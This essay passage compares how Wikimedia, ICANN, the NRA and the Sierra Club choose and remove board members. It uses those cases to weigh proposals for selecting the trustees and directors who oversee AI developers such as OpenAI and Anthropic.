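The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had ten trustees in 2015. Volunteer editors elected three, local volunteer organisations called chapters elected two, and the trustees elected four for their expertise. The founder, Jimmy Wales, had the last seat. This structure dated from 2008, according to The Signpost (2015), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write.

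Outsiders picked half of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, but they could not stop the board from removing the trustees they picked. The Foundation has no members in the legal sense, and its bylaws let a majority of the trustees remove a colleague at any time, with or without cause, as The Signpost's *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee* (2015) explained.

James Heilman, an emergency doctor, won one of the editors' seats on the Wikimedia Foundation's board in June 2015, with more than 1,800 votes by his own account (Heilman 2016, *Transparency*). On 28 December he announced that the board had removed him. The vote was eight to two, with Heilman and Dariusz Jemielniak, another community representative, opposed (The Signpost 2016, *The crisis at New Montgomery Street*). The third trustee elected by editors must therefore have voted to remove him, as must both trustees chosen by the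 chapters. The Foundation's communications chief believed that the board had never removed a member before.

The Wikimedia Foundation's board first explained its removal of James Heilman, a trustee elected by editors, as a matter of "mutual trust". A week later it added that the trustees had lacked confidence in his discretion, his judgment and his ability to keep board information confidential. Heilman told The Signpost (*The WMF's age of discontent*, 2016) that this was an attempt to discredit him and distract people from the real issues. He said he had found a culture of secrecy on the board and argued against it. If he had leaked confidential papers, his colleagues had a decent reason to remove him. But the editors had no way to find out whether he had, and the board did not need to convince them.

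The editors did have some influence afterwards. They objected loudly to Arnnon Geshuri, a trustee the board had just appointed, because of his part in a legal case about technology companies' treatment of their employees (The Signpost's *Community objections to new Board trustee* (2016)). He resigned before the end of January. The editors' vote had not protected Heilman from removal, but they elected him again in 2017 and the board seated him, about a year and a half after he was removed. Helen Toner had no such route back to OpenAI's board, because only the directors who replaced her could have re-elected her.

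A resolution in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Amended Bylaws Articles IV & V (2020)* (2020) now allows the board to have between nine and sixteen trustees. Editors and affiliated groups select up to eight, the board appoints up to seven, and Wales keeps the founder's seat. The Foundation still has no members, and its bylaws still allow a trustee to be removed before the end of a term. A standing committee oversees the elections, as *Wikimedia Foundation elections committee* describes, but the board appoints that committee, so the trustees choose who oversees the elections for about half their own seats.

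### ICANN's committee and its community

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Its decisions are worth a lot of money to registries, the companies that run endings such as .com. Outside bodies nominate fifteen of its sixteen voting directors (BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims*), and the chief executive has the other seat.

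A nominating committee picks eight of the fifteen directors. Delegates from ICANN's community bodies sit on the committee, and anyone may apply to it for a board seat. Directors who want another term from the committee have to apply again. In one round, according to a trade report on Acorn Newsbot, the committee had 78 candidates for seven posts, including the board seats of ICANN's chair and vice-chair. Neither the OpenAI Foundation's chair nor the chair of Anthropic's trust has to apply to a committee of outsiders for another term.

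An outside committee can still be too close to the industry. In September 2025 a former ICANN director complained to the chair that the board had repeatedly failed to adopt safeguards for "unaffiliated" directors, those without ties to interested parties. Independent reviews of the nominating committee had recommended such safeguards in 2007 and 2018. He thought this failure was part of the reason Chris Chapman, whom he considered a very good director, was not reappointed (CircleID's *Failure in ICANN's Governance Framework* (2025)). This is one man's view of a colleague he admired, but it shows that moving the choice outside the board can shift disputes about industry capture to the committee.

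Until 2016 the American government oversaw some of ICANN's work, and ICANN's community wanted a replacement when that oversight ended. Reformers created a body, the Empowered Community, and made it the sole designator, with the right to appoint and remove directors (BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members*). It can also reject budgets and ordinary bylaw changes. The reformers had considered giving ICANN a single legal member, which would have had broad rights over the corporation under California law, but rejected the idea.

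Five groups decide what the Empowered Community does. They represent governments, individual internet users, the organisations that allocate addresses, the managers of country endings such as .uk, and people concerned with generic endings such as .com. To remove a director whom the nominating committee chose, one group has to accept a petition and find another to support it. After a public forum, at least three of the five must vote for removal, and any two groups can block the removal by objecting. Recalling the whole board takes four groups. A group that nominated a director can decide on that director's removal mostly by itself, but only by a three-quarters majority.

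The groups do not appear to have removed anyone. In 2025 the users' group petitioned against the board's decision to postpone a review of ICANN's accountability indefinitely. Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* called this the first attempt by any group to use the Empowered Community's powers against ICANN. The other four groups had 21 days to respond. The petition failed because the generic-names group put off its vote until after the deadline, and the governments and the address organisations took no public position. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* reports that a later petition, against a bylaw change, ended on 9 June because too few groups would support it.

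The power to remove directors can keep them careful even when unused, and the country-code group takes it seriously enough to have published detailed removal procedures in May 2026 (ICANN 2026). But both petitions failed before the groups had jointly considered their merits. If five groups with different interests rarely agree even to discuss a complaint, directors probably have little to fear from them collectively. Losing a renewal, as Chapman did, is a much more realistic threat.

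The community powers also did not cover a decision that many people cared about. In 2019 the organisation that controlled the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm. The address group asked ICANN for documents so that it could decide whether to use its powers, but Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* pointed out that those powers did not include approving or rejecting such a transfer. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more effect than the electors, although he had no vote for any director. He then urged ICANN to refuse the transfer, and it did so in April 2020.

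### Low turnout and organised minorities

In 2000 ICANN invited internet users around the world to elect five directors online, one for each region. About 76,000 people completed registration and some 34,000 voted. More than half of the voters were in the Asia-Pacific region, where companies and governments had encouraged people to register, while only 130 people voted in Africa. Two of the winners, Karl Auerbach in North America and Andy Müller-Maguhn in Europe, were outspoken critics of ICANN, which is an argument for public elections if the aim is to choose directors who will object. But 130 voters were too few to represent a continent, and a company could easily have recruited that many. ICANN soon dropped the public vote in favour of the nominating committee.

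Low turnout makes a small, determined group powerful. In one night at the National Rifle Association's 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, about a thousand of its roughly one million members removed leaders who wanted it to concentrate on sport and conservation. The winners turned the association into a campaign against gun control, and it has remained one. Whether they captured the NRA or rescued it depends on what one thinks its purpose was.

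The Sierra Club had a similar fight in 2004, when candidates who wanted it to oppose immigration ran for its board. Outside groups urged sympathisers to join the club and vote for them. The club's established leaders campaigned hard against the challengers, who lost badly in an election with an unusually high turnout of roughly a fifth of the members. So members can defend a mission when they notice a threat to it, but someone has to alert them each time, and a quiet attempt might succeed.

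An AI developer's users would make an awkward electorate for the same reasons. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, few of them would study the candidates, and OpenAI could promote its preferred candidates to all of them. Competitors could recruit voters too. Wikimedia avoids part of this problem by requiring voters to have made a minimum number of recent edits, but paying for a chatbot doesn't show much commitment to its maker's mission.

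### Employees

Most published proposals for AI developers would give the vote to a narrower group than the public. Each needs to address whether anyone can buy or pressure the electors, whether they know enough to choose well, and who can remove them.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein argue for giving workers more power. They point to Germany, where workers in companies with more than 2,000 employees elect half of the supervisory board, although the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. They also cite Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees stock with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021, and they expect its employees to control the board eventually. But Ginkgo's founders hold this stock too, so it can also give more power to the people employees are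 supposed to check.

Employees know far more about an AI developer than any outsider, including its test results and which managers ignore warnings. Schneider and his colleagues admit that employees may not act in the public interest when a relatively small group stands to become rich. This was a problem at OpenAI in November 2023, when many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees are also easy to pressure, because managers decide their pay and can dismiss them. A secret ballot would reduce that pressure but not the financial incentive from their shares.

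Giving employees one or two seats on a mission body seems more promising than giving them a majority. A trustee elected by staff could tell the others what managers had left out, and the others could outvote that trustee if he or she cared too much about the share price. Anthropic's employees have a vote on changes to the trust, but not on who its members are.

### Governments and citizens

Abdul El-Sayed proposed the most sweeping change during his campaign for the US Senate in Michigan. His plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), would have the public appoint or elect just over half the directors of every company that develops the most advanced AI. That would include at least four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust could no longer choose a majority. The OpenAI Foundation could no longer choose a majority of OpenAI's directors either. The plan doesn't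 specify whether officials or voters would choose the public's directors, which would greatly affect who could influence them.

El-Sayed compares his idea to the Federal Reserve, but officials in Washington appoint only three of the nine directors at each of the Fed's regional banks. A more useful part of his plan would ban public directors from working for any major technology company afterwards. A similar rule for Anthropic's trustees would probably have kept Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from leaving the trust for a senior job at the company.

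Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). According to *An End to AI Competition* by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the stock and pick directors for each company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the government to have equal representation on each board. At Anthropic, the right to pick directors would matter more than the stock, because the founders' 50.1 per cent would still decide any general election.

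The commission could hire experts, and voters could eventually replace the president who chose its members. But it would be open to political pressure, and whoever captured it would gain influence over every large AI developer in the country, whereas capturing Anthropic's trust gives no influence over OpenAI. The fund would also pay dividends to taxpayers, giving the public's representatives a financial reason to want the companies to grow quickly. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's aims of public control and a share of the profits, but not his method. Sanders's bill has little chance of passing while Republicans control Congress.

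OpenAI has considered giving the US government 5 per cent of its stock, and Sam Altman has suggested public ownership without the board seats that Sanders wants (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). Such a stake would give the government a reason to want high profits but no new way to replace a director.

A randomly chosen group of citizens would be harder for a company to capture than a commission, because the company cannot know in advance whom to win over. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the Texas law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 such people to choose the written principles that guide AI models, rather than to elect directors. Its members would spend three months learning about AI and serve for two years. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a rotating council of experts and members of the public, which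 could hold a seat on the company's board.

Such a council could also elect trustees. Most members would begin with little knowledge of corporate boards, so their choice would depend heavily on who briefed them and who drew up the list of candidates. If the company did both, it could steer the result without lobbying anyone. Members would leave after two years, so there would be no need to remove them, but also no way to punish them for a bad choice.

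### Several nominators, or none

Splitting the choice of trustees among several institutions, roughly as ICANN does, would make capture by the company harder. Suppose five institutions, such as a scientific academy, a university and a consumer group, each choose one trustee, and each has a one in five chance of falling under the company's influence. If those chances are independent, the company ends up with at least three friendly trustees about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if one institution chose them all.

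However, the chances would not be fully independent, because AI companies fund research at many universities and give money to nonprofits, and a company with a large budget could support all five. Each institution would also need someone able to judge candidates. An academy of sciences could probably judge safety researchers well, but it might be worse at telling who would stand up to a chief executive.

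The nominators should probably not be able to recall their trustees whenever they dislike a vote, because a company that won over a nominator could then use it to remove a sitting trustee. ICANN tells its directors to act in the organisation's interests, not as representatives of the bodies that nominated them, and its three-quarters rule makes early removal difficult. The members or governing boards of the five institutions could replace the people who made the nominations, though the nominations would seldom be their reason for doing so.

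Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, argue instead that an oversight body should control its own membership, have secure funding and draw its members from many regions and cultures (Yoshino and Lemos (2026), *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). They want to stop a company from punishing its overseers, and a body that chooses its own members does make that harder. But an elector independent of the company could also protect the overseers, and might notice if they had all begun to think alike. Yoshino and Lemos's own board would also gain from their advice.

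### An attorney general's approval

Campaigners who distrust OpenAI's directors have mostly turned to public officials who already have authority over charities. In the 2025 open letter Not for Private Gain, former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofits asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on restructuring. They also wanted the board to have independence, expertise and its own staff, and asked the attorneys general to oversee these changes or appoint an independent body to do so. Lucian Bebchuk, the critic of staggered boards, also signed.

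In Public Citizen's *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, 'Conflicted and Compromised' OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed*, Robert Weissman urged the two attorneys general to bypass the old board and send at least $30 billion to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI. A new charity would start without the old directors' loyalties, but someone would have to choose its first board, and it might have had no power over OpenAI's models. The attorneys general instead left the existing directors in place and attached conditions.

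In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look again at whether the Foundation's governance was independent enough (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). It said Altman's text messages with Microsoft's executives about possible directors raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board, but this overstates what the messages show.

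Suppose Bonta could veto new Foundation directors, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general could object to new trustees at Hershey. He would be reasonably well informed, because the 2025 agreement entitles his office to meet a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior executives quarterly, as Not For Private Gain noted. Voters could remove him, but few would choose an attorney general for his views on one charity's directors. He also needs campaign money, and OpenAI is an important employer in his state.

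His staff would be good at spotting conflicts of interest. They might have objected to a director whose company buys OpenAI's services, for example, and a veto could have forced the Foundation to find someone else. They would have had less reason to object to the people who have joined Anthropic's trust since 2023, who are all distinguished and are not allowed to own Anthropic stock. The trust still ended up without an AI safety specialist, and a veto over individual candidates would not have changed that.
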